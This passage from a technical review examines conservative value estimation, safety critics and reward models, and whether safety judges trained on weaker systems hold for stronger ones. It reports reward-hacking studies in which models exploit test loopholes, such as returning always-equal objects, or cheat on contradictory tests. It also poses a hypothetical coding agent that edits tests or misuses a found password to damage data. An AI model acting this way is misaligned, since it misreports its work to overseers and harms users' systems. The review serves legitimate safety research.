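For a critic that predicts harm, everything above applies with the sign reversed. An optimiser selects the action with the lowest predicted harm, so it tends to choose actions whose harm the critic underestimates. For example, the lowest of ten standard normal errors averages −1.54.

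Errors about harm can also matter more than errors about reward. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that a reward critic only needs to rank actions correctly, while underestimating harm can lead to an unsafe policy. Designers usually compare predicted harm with a fixed limit, so a harm critic that ranks every action correctly but scores them all too low will still let unsafe ones through. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) responds by raising the harm estimates for unsafe and unfamiliar actions.

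Many safety judges, however, are one-step classifiers, which mark a single answer or action as safe or unsafe. They are trained on recorded labels, and the prediction for one action never becomes part of the target for another, so errors can't compound to e/(1 − γ). Errors could still compound if a developer used the classifier to label new data and then trained its successor on those labels.

Missing data, training mismatch and selection by an optimiser all affect a one-step classifier as much as a critic. Suppose ten actions are all harmful, each with a true harm score one standard error above the limit. If a system chooses among them without regard to the classifier, the classifier will wrongly pass its choice 16% of the time. If the system tries all ten and keeps whichever scores safest, that rises to 82%, assuming the classifier's errors are independent. Training against the classifier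 can search far more than ten actions.

One of the Atari experiments comes close to this case. Ostrovski and colleagues removed bootstrapping and trained the copied agent to predict the total reward that actually followed each recorded action, which is ordinary supervised learning. Its error on the recorded data became small, but when it chose actions by these predictions, its performance collapsed as it had with bootstrapping.

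This was a harsher test than most safety classifiers face. A game lasts for many steps, and each mistake can lead to situations the record does not cover. The network had also learned only from the game, while a safety classifier usually starts from a language model that has read a great deal about harm. That difference could be important, because the decline was much smaller when the researchers froze every layer of the copied network except the last. The frozen layers came from an agent that had learned from its own play, so the copy started with a good representation of the game and had less freedom to extrapolate badly.

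## What does conservative Q-learning fix, and what does it cost?

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) proposed lowering the critic's estimates for unfamiliar actions, whereas batch-constrained Q-learning forbids those actions. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate is then less likely to choose one only because extrapolation error inflated its estimate. The drawback is that good unfamiliar actions get lower estimates too.

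### The penalty

Conservative Q-learning trains the critic to minimise half the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the usual target y, plus a penalty:

α × (average Q over the new policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions).

Reducing the penalty means lowering the estimates for actions the new policy favours and raising them for recorded actions. The number α sets how strongly this happens. If the new policy acts exactly as the recorded system did, the two averages are equal and the penalty is zero.

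When the critic is a table, the result has an exact formula. In a given situation, let p(a) be the new policy's probability of an action and q(a) its frequency in the record. The part of the total that depends on Q(a) is

α[p(a) − q(a)]Q(a) + ½q(a)[Q(a) − y(a)]².

Its derivative with respect to Q(a) is zero when

Q(a) = y(a) − α[p(a)/q(a) − 1].

The fraction is the density ratio w, so each estimate falls by α(w − 1). This lowers the estimated value of actions that the new policy takes more often than the recorded system did, and slightly raises it for actions that the new policy takes less often.

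For the coding agents, suppose α = 0.01 and the record contains one case where an agent changed a setting. By luck nothing broke, so the target for that action is 1.4, although its true value is −1.

| Action | Ratio, w | Target | Penalty | Conservative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the code | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.798 |
| Report failure | 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.007 | 0.307 |
| Edit the test | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.005 | −0.495 |
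| Change the setting | 200 | 1.40 | 1.99 | −0.590 |

Without the penalty, an agent choosing the highest value would change the setting. With it, the agent fixes the code.

But the penalty depends only on the ratio between the two agents' rates of taking an action. Suppose the rare action were a new and better fix, which the weaker agent found once in 1,000 attempts and the stronger one uses in 200 of 1,000. Its estimate would also drop by 1.99. If the fix were worth 1, its estimate would be −0.99, which is lower than the estimate for editing the test.

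The penalties average 0.398 when weighted by how often the stronger agent takes each action. This is α times the chi-square divergence between the two agents, which is 39.8, so the average penalty on a policy is proportional to a standard measure of the coverage gap.

For neural networks, Kumar and colleagues mostly used a version that replaces the average over the new policy's actions with a soft maximum over all actions. Training then pushes down hardest on the critic's highest current estimates. The change takes about 20 lines of code and needs no separate model of the recorded system.

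### What the theorems guarantee

Kumar and colleagues prove their strongest bound for a simpler penalty that leaves out the average over recorded actions. With this penalty, each update lowers every estimate by αw. If α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, the estimate for every action in every recorded situation is at most its true value.

With the full penalty, the policy's estimated value in each recorded situation, averaged over its actions, is at most the true value, but estimates for individual actions can still be too high. In the table, the penalty raises the estimate for editing the test by 0.005, although that action is harmful. The increase is never more than α per update, but it goes to actions the weaker system took often, including harmful ones.

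The bound on average has the form

estimated value ≤ true value − α × (discounted sum of χ² over future situations) + sampling error.

Because the penalties are summed over steps, caution builds up over long tasks, much as errors do. If the coding agent faced the same choice at every step, with γ = 0.99, the penalties would lower the policy's estimated value by 0.398/(1 − 0.99), or about 40. For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step would add up to 100.

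Kumar and colleagues accepted the weaker guarantee because a bound on every action makes the estimates much too low. On one Hopper dataset, the full method underestimated the policy's true return by about 7, and the simpler version underestimated it by about 157. A common alternative, which takes the lowest estimate from 20 critics, overestimated it by 885,000.

Neither theorem covers unseen actions, because both proofs assume, for simplicity, that every action occurs at least once in every recorded situation. The frequency q in the formula is counted from the record, so the assumption fails whenever the changed setting never appears, which happens in 37% of records of 1,000 attempts. A language model has far more possible answers than any record can hold, so the assumption fails for nearly all of them.

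When q is zero, no squared error opposes the penalty. If the estimates are stored in a table, training would push this one down without limit unless the developer restricts estimates to a fixed range. In a neural network, the result depends on how changing one estimate affects the others. The estimates for unseen actions will probably come out low, as the designers intended, but the theorems don't prove that they will. The theorems also cover only situations in the record, and a more capable system may reach others.

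Conservative Q-learning also doesn't correct wrong labels. If a weak labeller had scored every edited test as a success worth 1, the conservative estimate for editing the test would be 1.005, and the agent would choose to edit the test rather than fix the code.

### Benchmark results, then and now

In 2020 tests on simulated robots, conservative Q-learning about matched the best earlier methods when a single policy had produced all the data. When the data came from a mix of policies, it often scored two to three times as high as those methods. Safety labels collected from several older models would be mixed data of this kind. With 1% of the recorded play from the Atari game Q*bert, conservative Q-learning scored 14,012, against 384 for the best earlier method. With 10% of the data, however, an earlier method beat it on two of the five games tested.

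Conservative Q-learning is no longer among the strongest methods. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) lists average scores on nine simulated movement tasks, where 100 is again roughly expert level. Conservative Q-learning scores 78.3, and plain imitation of the data scores 50.4. ReBRAC, which penalises distance from the recorded actions, scores 89.7, and EDAC, which uses a large group of critics and relies on their lower estimates, scores 92.9. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) compares its method with nine others on a newer benchmark, but not with conservative Q-learning.

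Researchers still build on conservative Q-learning. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) adds occasional queries about which action is better. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the original for being too pessimistic and very sensitive to α. Their version computes its targets from many recorded steps instead of one. This keeps the estimates closer to the recorded system's values, so a milder penalty is enough.

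A safety team often has to steer a finished system that it can't retrain. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) tested this on simulated robots, using a conservative critic to guide a frozen policy. The guided policy did better than the unguided one in only 4 of 12 cases.

### Reversing the sign for harm

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reverses the sign of the penalty for a critic that predicts harm. With a tabular critic, this raises an action's predicted harm by α(w − 1).

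Their critic predicts the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a robot falling over, and learns from a simple signal that records whether one occurred. Training repeats these steps:

1. Set a threshold ε = (1 − γ)(L − F), where L is the permitted failure rate and F is the rate in the previous round.
2. At each moment, draw up to 100 actions from the current policy and take the one with the lowest predicted failure, even if its prediction is above ε.
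3. Add the outcome, including any failure, to the data.
4. Update the policy to earn more reward within the failure limit, keeping its KL divergence from the previous policy below δ, and retrain the critic with the reversed penalty.

The reversed penalty works against the bias that comes from choosing the lowest of 100 predictions. With high probability, the failure rate of each new policy is at most

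L + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)γA/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is sampling error, Δ is how much the critic overestimates harm, and A is the largest average change in failure risk, in any situation, from taking the new policy's action instead of the old one's.

The bound can easily be too loose to use. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 × A. If A is only 0.001, that term is 1.4, which already exceeds the maximum probability of 1. The critic's overestimate of harm, Δ, lowers the bound by 100 × Δ. Δ must therefore be at least about 0.004 to bring the bound below 1, and about 0.014 to bring it near the permitted rate.

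Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including a car avoiding traps, an arm pushing a block without toppling it, and a four-legged robot learning to walk. It reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods and performed the tasks similarly well or better. Two of the earlier methods also eventually got failures close to zero, but took longer.

Failures still occurred when the permitted rate was set to zero. The researchers attribute them to the critic's errors early in training, and note that their theorem limits the probability of failure but doesn't rule it out. Average failures fell below the limit after about 500 episodes, partly because the agent learned from its own failures. A critic trained only on a weaker system's old labels would not be corrected this way, so these results are weak evidence that it would protect a stronger system.

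### The price of caution

Kumar and colleagues show that, when their method stores a separate value for each state and action, it finds the policy that maximizes return on the recorded data minus a penalty proportional to the policy's chi-square divergence from the recorded system. If the coding agent makes a single choice with the targets in the table and α = 0.01, this policy fixes the code 96.8% of the time and changes the setting 3.2% of the time.

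If changing the setting is really worth −1, the cautious policy does better. It earns 0.74 on average, while an agent that trusted the target of 1.4 would earn −1. If this rare action is instead a better fix and really is worth 1.4, the cautious policy still uses it only 3.2% of the time and earns 0.82 instead of 1.4. With these numbers, the cautious policy earns more on average unless more than three in four such actions turn out to be good.

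Caution is much more valuable when the harm is more serious. If the bad outcome had a value of −100, the cautious policy would do better unless more than 99% of new actions were good. But it would still take the harmful action 3.2% of the time, so a developer would want a larger α, which would suppress good new actions even further.

For a safety monitor, the same drawback means needless refusals. The reversed penalty raises the predicted harm of a better but unfamiliar fix by 1.99, which puts it well above any limit a developer could set on a probability. The monitor would block the fix every time, even though nobody had judged it unsafe. A more capable system is useful largely because it does things its predecessor didn't, so these refusals would affect the most valuable part of its behaviour.

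Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, objected that a rare action and a wholly unseen one should not get the same treatment. They grouped similar entries in the record, trained more often on the smaller groups, and loosened the penalty by multiplying its average over recorded actions by 1 + δ. (This δ is unrelated to the limit on KL divergence.)

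Scores rose from 58.0 to 96.8 on data from a mediocre Hopper policy, but fell from 153.9 to 108.3 on expert data for a two-legged walker. When δ was too large, value estimates tended towards infinity and the reward towards zero.

In the tabular formula, loosening the penalty raises every estimate in a situation by the same amount, αδ, so it can't move a rare good action ahead of a common one in a single update. Training more often on rare examples can change that order by reducing their penalty. If the changed setting came up ten times as often, its penalty would fall from 1.99 to about 0.19. However, a harmful rare action would benefit as much as a good one, and the estimate would still depend on one example.

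Varying the amount of caution with the situation may work better than fixing it. Upadhyay found that the same penalty strength scored 77.4 on a walking task but 13.7 on a Hopper task, where no penalty scored 58.1. The full *UNIQ* method is more pessimistic where its critics' estimates differ more, and it also sets the penalty strength separately for each task. It averaged 85.2 on the nine movement tasks, compared with 81.6 for the method it modifies.

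New labels both reduce the penalty and supply evidence. If a developer adds 100 labelled attempts by the stronger coding agent to the 1,000 old ones, the combined record contains about 21 changed settings. The ratio falls from 200 to about 10, and the penalty falls from 1.99 to about 0.09. The estimate then depends mostly on the labels, so a good new action can score well, and a harmful one can score badly because of its labels rather than the penalty.

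### Conservative reward models for language models

Reward models for language models have the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can predict the recorded preferences well and still fail when developers train a policy against it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) notes that constraints on the policy, such as the usual KL penalty, reduce the problem but also limit what the policy can learn.

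Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, made the reward model itself conservative. They first trained it on preferences in the ordinary way. Then they repeatedly sampled 64 answers to each prompt, picked the one the model scored highest, and adjusted the model to score such answers lower relative to ordinary ones while still fitting the recorded preferences. An answer that scored highly only because of a gap in the data would lose its advantage, since no recorded preference supported the high score.

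They tested this on summarising posts, using models with one billion parameters. These are the shares of summaries that a larger language model preferred to human-written ones:

| Reward model | Policy trained with KL penalty | Policy trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Pessimism prevented the collapse, but its best result was hardly better than that of the ordinary model with a KL penalty. Combining pessimism with the penalty was worse than using either alone. Most encouragingly, the policy trained on the pessimistic model without a KL penalty still did well after moving far from its starting point, to a KL divergence of 114. This suggests that a system can be cautious about particular answers without staying close to its old behaviour.

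The accompanying theorem compares the result only with policies that the data cover. It also assumes that the reward model's class can represent the true reward exactly. A stronger system's new behaviour would often fall outside the theorem's guarantee.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) added caution after training. They trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical answers. They then used the network's error on a new answer to measure how unfamiliar that answer was, and subtracted this measure from the reward. In the tests, a three-billion-parameter model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and the method selected one.

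| Accuracy with 512 answers | Reward alone | Reward and caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning (BBH-Hard) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Caution did little harm to accuracy here. On school mathematics, accuracy rose steadily with the weight on caution, up to 81.0% at a weight of 0.8, then fell to 79.8% when caution was the only criterion. On the two harder sets, where the reward model was less reliable, ignoring it gave the best results.

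Familiar answers do well on these tests because a model's typical answer to a school problem is often right, while an unusual one often has a mistake or the wrong format. But a more capable system's best answer may be unlike anything in the old data. Yu and colleagues expect their method to work for safety too, but they did not test it on safety.

A developer applying the method to old safety labels would also need to use the weaker agent's answers to teach the network what is typical, since those are the answers people labelled. Yu and colleagues trained their network on answers from the model under test. The stronger coding agent changes the setting in 20% of its attempts, so a network trained on its answers would treat the changed setting as typical and penalize it little.

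Some errors come from the change of system itself. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, study judges that look at a partly finished solution and predict whether the model will reach the right answer. If the labels come from system 1 and the judge scores system 2, the error is

prediction − P₂ = (prediction − P₁) + (P₁ − P₂),

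where P₁ and P₂ are the two systems' true probabilities of success from that point. More labels from system 1 can shrink the judge's own error, but not the difference between the systems.

In the experiments, the labels reflected a strong model's success rate but the judge scored a weaker model, so the judge's predictions were too high. The correction is to train several judges and give more weight to the lower predictions. Two equally trusted predictions of 0.2 and 0.6 average 0.40, and a fairly strong correction lowers that to about 0.25. The correction changes nothing if the judges all agree, and judges trained on the same old labels may well agree about an action missing from their training data.

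Conservative Q-learning lowers predictions to correct overestimates, but labels from a weaker system tend to make the judge underestimate a stronger system's chance of success, because the stronger system finishes more of what it starts. Lowering those predictions further makes them worse. On a harmful task, the underestimate makes the stronger system look less dangerous than it is, so a cautious developer would have to raise the prediction.

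## Does a safety label keep its meaning when a more capable system acts?

A car travelling at 20 m/s is 30 m from a wall. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes v²/(2a) metres. A car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 m, so it hits the wall at 10 m/s. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m, so it stops 5 m short of the wall. Every record of the weaker car in this situation would correctly carry the label "crash followed", but that label would be wrong for the stronger car.

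More data from the weaker car would not help. Suppose both cars pass the 30 m mark at 20 m/s equally often, so the density ratio there is 1. The weaker car's data then covers that moment perfectly, and another thousand of its runs would only add another thousand crashes.

The reason is that a label recording whether harm followed depends on everything the system did next. Let H(s,a) be the probability that harm follows action a in situation s. Then

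H(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) × H(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next situations s′, and H(s′) is 1 if the harm has already happened there. The probabilities P(s′|s,a) are the same for both systems. H(s′) is not, because it depends on who acts from there on. If the record also covered what the stronger system does later, a developer could correct the labels by reweighting whole runs. But the weaker car never brakes at 8 m/s², so it has no safe stops to reweight.

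Labels can also understate the risk from a stronger agent. Suppose the weaker coding agent opens a file containing a database password in 500 of its 1,000 attempts, and never manages to do anything with the password. All 500 cases are labeled "no harm followed". The stronger agent also opens the file in 500 of 1,000 attempts, but in 50 of them it uses the password to get past an obstacle and damages live data. Those 50 harmful runs all start with an action that was labeled "no harm followed" every time the weaker agent took it.

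If the stronger system can do everything the weaker one can and more, it can make the risk of harm from any situation at least as low, or at least as high, as the weaker one could. Labels based on the weaker system's outcomes therefore tend to overstate the risk of accidents that the stronger system would try to avoid, and to understate the risk of harms that it might cause in pursuit of a goal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour, some of which developers had thought impossible. Anecdotes can't show how common such behaviour is, but these do show that it is risky to label something safe because developers think the system can't use it.

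A label about the action itself, such as "the agent edited the test", is less affected by this problem. It is still affected if the labeller was implicitly predicting what would happen next, as someone might when labelling the opening of a password file "safe".

### A case from mathematics

When a model judges each step of a mathematical solution, its labels can depend on how capable it is. One automated way to label a step is to have a model finish the solution from there several times and check the final answers. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels made this way by four models with human labels. The models marked correct steps as wrong mostly on questions they rarely solved. The more capable models could also recover from a wrong step and reach the right answer, which led them to mark the step as correct.

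Using a larger model to finish the solutions improved the labels only slightly. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), labels from general-purpose Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters agreed with human labels 61.0%, 61.0% and 63.1% of the time. Agreement rose to about 67–71% when the researchers used another model to identify solutions that had succeeded only by correcting the step being labeled, and stopped counting those as successes.

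Ding and colleagues instead divide the model's success rate from a given step by its overall success rate on the question, and cap the result at 1. If a weak model solves a question 20% of the time overall and 10% of the time from that step, the corrected label is 0.5. A strong model with rates of 80% and 40% gets the same label. This let them combine labels from three models of different ability, and the resulting judge did better than one trained on a large human-labelled dataset.

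The same correction would be hard to use for safety. It assumes a step changes every model's chances in the same proportion, and it needs some successes. The weaker coding agent never misuses the password, so both of its rates are zero and their ratio is undefined.

### What safe demonstrations teach

A developer could try to avoid outcome labels by using inverse constraint learning, which infers the underlying rule from safe behaviour. The algorithm is given the reward the demonstrator was seeking and looks for rewarding behaviour that the demonstrator avoided. It then infers that something about that behaviour was off limits. The developer hopes to recover the hazard itself, such as the position of a wall, and reuse that information for any vehicle.

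*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method recovers the backward reachable tube, where failure has become inevitable, rather than the failure set, where failure has already happened. For a car heading toward a wall at 20 m/s, the failure set is the wall. The tube starts 40 m before the wall for the weaker car and 25 m before it for the stronger one.

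Their lemma proves that two experts who seek the same reward have exactly the same best policies, even if one has to avoid only the failure set and the other has to avoid the whole tube. A policy that never fails has to stay out of the tube, because every path from there leads to failure, and a policy that stays out of the tube also avoids the failure set, which is inside it. Safe demonstrations therefore can't show which rule the expert was following.

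The theorem establishes that an ideal learner recovers the tube. The proof compares the expert with a policy trained without any constraint, and assumes that both act randomly enough to go everywhere they can. The unconstrained policy then visits every state, while the expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The best classifier for telling their states apart gives each state the score

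c(s) = log[ρ_learner(s)/ρ_expert(s)],

where ρ is how often each policy visits s. The score is infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else. This is the logarithm of a density ratio, so the learned constraint is simply the region that the expert's data don't cover. If the expert had stayed away from some state for another reason, the classifier would mark that state as forbidden too.

Qadri and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushed it. An agile version could change its speed and turn about twice as sharply as a non-agile one. The researchers collected about 200 demonstrations from each version, learned a constraint from each set, and compared each constraint with a numerical calculation of the true tube. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the constraint for the non-agile car was larger. For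 the agile car, the tube was hardly bigger than the obstacle, which may explain why earlier work with agile robots seemed to recover the hazard itself. The test was small, with three state variables and one obstacle.

They also worked out how a constraint should transfer between systems. A constraint learned from a very agile system is close to the true failure set, so a less agile system can use it and calculate how early to brake. A constraint learned from a less agile system makes a more agile system too cautious. The stronger car, for example, would have to stay out of the zone between 25 m and 40 m, although it could stop from there.

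The paper proposes, but does not test, learning a constraint from each of several systems with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all of them forbid. This intersection should be closer to the true failure set. But the tubes are nested, with the most agile system's innermost, so the intersection is the tube of the most capable demonstrator. Adding ten weaker cars would not change it. The remedy also can't help with the password, because it only removes prohibitions. A developer worried about misuse would need to combine the dangers found by every system, and would still miss any that none of them could exploit.

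### Why one constraint did transfer

Earlier experiments look like a counterexample. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. They then applied it to Point, a much simpler robot rewarded for moving in a circle, and to an Ant with two legs disabled. Both learned to perform about as well as an expert that knew the true constraint.

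The constraint required every robot to stay out of the same fixed region, x < −3. For Point, the researchers also retrained the constraint on Ant's x and y coordinates alone, because the rest of Ant's state described a body that Point doesn't have. A constraint based only on position can't encode how fast Ant was moving or how long it needed to stop. The damaged Ant was also less capable than the original, and according to Qadri and colleagues, transfer is easier in that direction.

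Even with such a simple rule, transfer depended on the learning method, and good results on the original robot did not guarantee it. A competing method matched that of Anwar and colleagues on the original Ant but failed on both new robots. Its constraint prevented every violation but forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than ones trained with no constraint.

For safety labels, the closest equivalent to a position limit is a rule about the action, such as "do not use credentials you were not given". Such a rule will probably apply to a stronger system, as long as the judge has really learned the rule and can recognise a violation in that system's output.

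### Capability thresholds

A scoring rule can also be accurate for everything a weak system does and fail on a strong one. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward without doing what the designer wanted. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic study of how reward hacking changes with an agent's capability. They built nine flawed "proxy" rewards across four simulated environments (traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid), trained agents on them, and measured the true reward separately.

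| What they varied | Environment | Result as capability rose |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 | All four | True reward fell for five of the nine proxies |
| Length of training | Riverraid | True reward rose with the proxy at first, then fell |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | Proxy reward stayed about the same; true reward fell |
| Accuracy of observations | Epidemic | Proxy reward stayed about the same; true reward fell slightly |

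Performance fell suddenly for four of the five proxies where larger models did worse. In one traffic task, the true aim was a short average journey and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller models merged their car onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Models above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road. Average speed went up because the other cars didn't have to slow down, but the average journey got longer because the stopped car never arrived.

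A developer who checked the proxy only on the smaller models would have found little wrong with it. In most of the environments, proxy and true reward were strongly correlated even where hacking occurred, and the correlation was higher early in training. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how much each policy's actions differed from those of a smaller, trusted model. Guessing would score 50%, and each of their three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks.

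Four of the proxies caused no such fall. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger models flew better, passed more checkpoints and generally scored higher on both rewards. A flawed reward does harm only if greater capability lets the agent raise the proxy at the expense of the true reward, and it is hard to predict whether it will.

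### Do more capable language models hack more?

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence of a threshold. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that left three loopholes, such as returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. With the same flawed reward and amount of training, the final rate of hacking was 8% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for the 7-billion model and 65% for the 14-billion model. Three sizes are too few to locate a threshold, but labels from the smallest model would contain few examples of the hacking that the largest did most of the time.

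Early in training, most of the largest model's solutions that passed the flawed tests were correct. Sustained hacking began only after about 164 training steps, and by the end the model's pass rate was 86% on the flawed tests and 12% on the full ones. When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes partway through, the model switched to the third.

Results for finished commercial models are mixed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of realistic software tasks. But newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. On a set of shorter problems, stricter wording in the instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, so these rates measure willingness to cheat as well as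 ability.

Other benchmarks point the opposite way. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found no significant trend in reward hacking over time across developers, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. Those results were updated in May 2026 to include Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and never used an exploit, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build whole programs and compared their pass rates on visible and hidden tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. But the gap also includes honest failures, such as a program whose features work separately but not together.

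Task difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that hacking increased with difficulty for most of the five models it tested. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that two small models returned to hacking sooner when researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update. A more capable model can solve more of a fixed benchmark honestly, so it has less reason to cheat there. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that hacking may have moved to harder tasks.

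As systems become more capable, a passed test could become more trustworthy on an old benchmark but less trustworthy in use. Suppose a weaker system honestly solves 50% of its tasks and finds an exploit for 10% of the rest. It passes 55% of the time, and one pass in 11 is false, meaning it came from an exploit. A stronger system honestly solves 90% of the same tasks and finds an exploit for 60% of the rest, so only one pass in 16 is false. Developers then give the stronger system harder tasks, of which it can honestly solve 50%. If it still finds exploits for 60% of the rest, it passes 80% of the time, and three passes in eight are false.

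## Do judges trained on weaker systems' behaviour work on stronger ones?

Researchers test this by training a judge on one system's behaviour, freezing it, and using it to score another system. Judges often do worse on the new system, and sometimes much worse. But in nearly every test, something besides capability also changed, such as the model's family, the format of its output or the topic. These changes seem to explain most of the losses, and only a small part can be confidently attributed to capability.

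### Frozen rewards and new policies

A learned reward can fail even when the training setup barely changes. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model alongside an agent, froze the reward model, and used it to train a second agent from scratch. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the second agent used the same learning algorithm and differed only in its random starting point.

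McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of labelling, up to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of labelled comparisons the same. The first agent improved with more training, but the second got worse. They suspect that too many of the labels covered good behaviour. An agent that trains for 8 million steps soon runs well, so most of its labelled clips show good running. A new agent starts by moving at random, and the reward model had few labelled examples of that.

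A simpler task shows how this can happen. An agent moves between two rooms and earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first agents mostly stayed inside, so few labels covered the outer room, and the reward model sometimes wrongly gave high scores there. Some of the second agents pursued those scores and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models removed these failures because the average had fewer extreme scores in the outer room.

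The labels came from the true reward, so a weak labeller can't have caused the failures. Greater capability can't have caused them either, since the new agents were no more capable than the old ones. The data covered good performance and the new agent started out performing badly, which is the reverse of the gap that worries safety teams.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports more success. The researchers started with hand-written rewards with known flaws, in environments that Pan and colleagues had used, and learned a correction to add to each reward. In every round, they trained a policy on the current reward, collected preferences between its runs and those of a fixed reference policy, and adjusted the correction to fit those preferences.

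Two further terms in the training loss limit the correction. One keeps the correction close to zero on pairs of runs that the original reward already ranked correctly. The other favours lowering the worse run's score over raising the better run's on pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly.

The researchers then froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies from different random seeds. In traffic control, epidemic policy and insulin dosing, the new policies were close to the best achievable. When training ran longer than it had during the repair, results stayed the same or improved for traffic and the epidemic, but eventually got worse for insulin dosing.

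The repair may have worked well because the preference data included runs by policies that had just exploited an earlier version of the reward. The insulin result suggests that this has a limit. A theorem in the paper guarantees that, under strong assumptions, a policy that has stopped changing between rounds does at least as well as the reference policy. One assumption is that each round finds the best possible policy for the current reward, but real training stops before reaching it. A longer run can then find higher-scoring behaviour that the preference data doesn't include.

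Extra training is one way to make a system more capable, so the insulin case is some evidence that a reward that was good enough for a weaker optimiser can fail with a stronger one. However, insulin is only one of three environments, and it was tested with three seeds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair, which is little help to a developer who wants the new system to be stronger.

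### Step-by-step judges in mathematics

In mathematics, researchers have used judges on systems clearly more capable than the ones that supplied the training data. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained judges to score each step of a solution, using data from two models with seven billion parameters each. They labelled each step by the method that Ding and colleagues examined, having the model that wrote the solution try 16 times to finish it from that step.

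They compared three ways of turning the results into a label. One uses the share of attempts that succeeded, and another gives full marks if any attempt succeeded. Their own method lies between the two:

label = (1/η) × ln(1 − p + p × e^η),

where p is the share that succeeded and η controls how lenient the label is. With η = 10, a step from which one attempt in 16 succeeded gets a label of 0.72, compared with 0.06 under the first method. A lenient label should depend less on the ability of the model that finished the solutions, because even one success counts for a lot.

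The researchers then took judges trained on data from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct and used them on OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B. The DeepSeek model solves 42.8% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The second model solves 66.2% of a 500-problem subset with a single answer. These are its scores on that subset when a judge chose from several answers:

| Answers to choose from | Zhang and colleagues' labels | Share of successes | Any success |
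|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69.1% | 67.5% | 69.2% |
| 16 | 70.5% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| 64 | 70.4% | 68.3% | 68.8% |

All three judges helped the stronger model, by up to about four percentage points. But more answers soon stopped helping, and two of the judges did slightly worse with 64 answers than with 16.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge scores steps low if the weaker model could not reach the answer from them, even if the stronger model could. This is the same problem as with the two braking cars. The leniently labelled judge held up best with 64 answers, which fits this explanation, but the even more lenient "any success" labels did worse.

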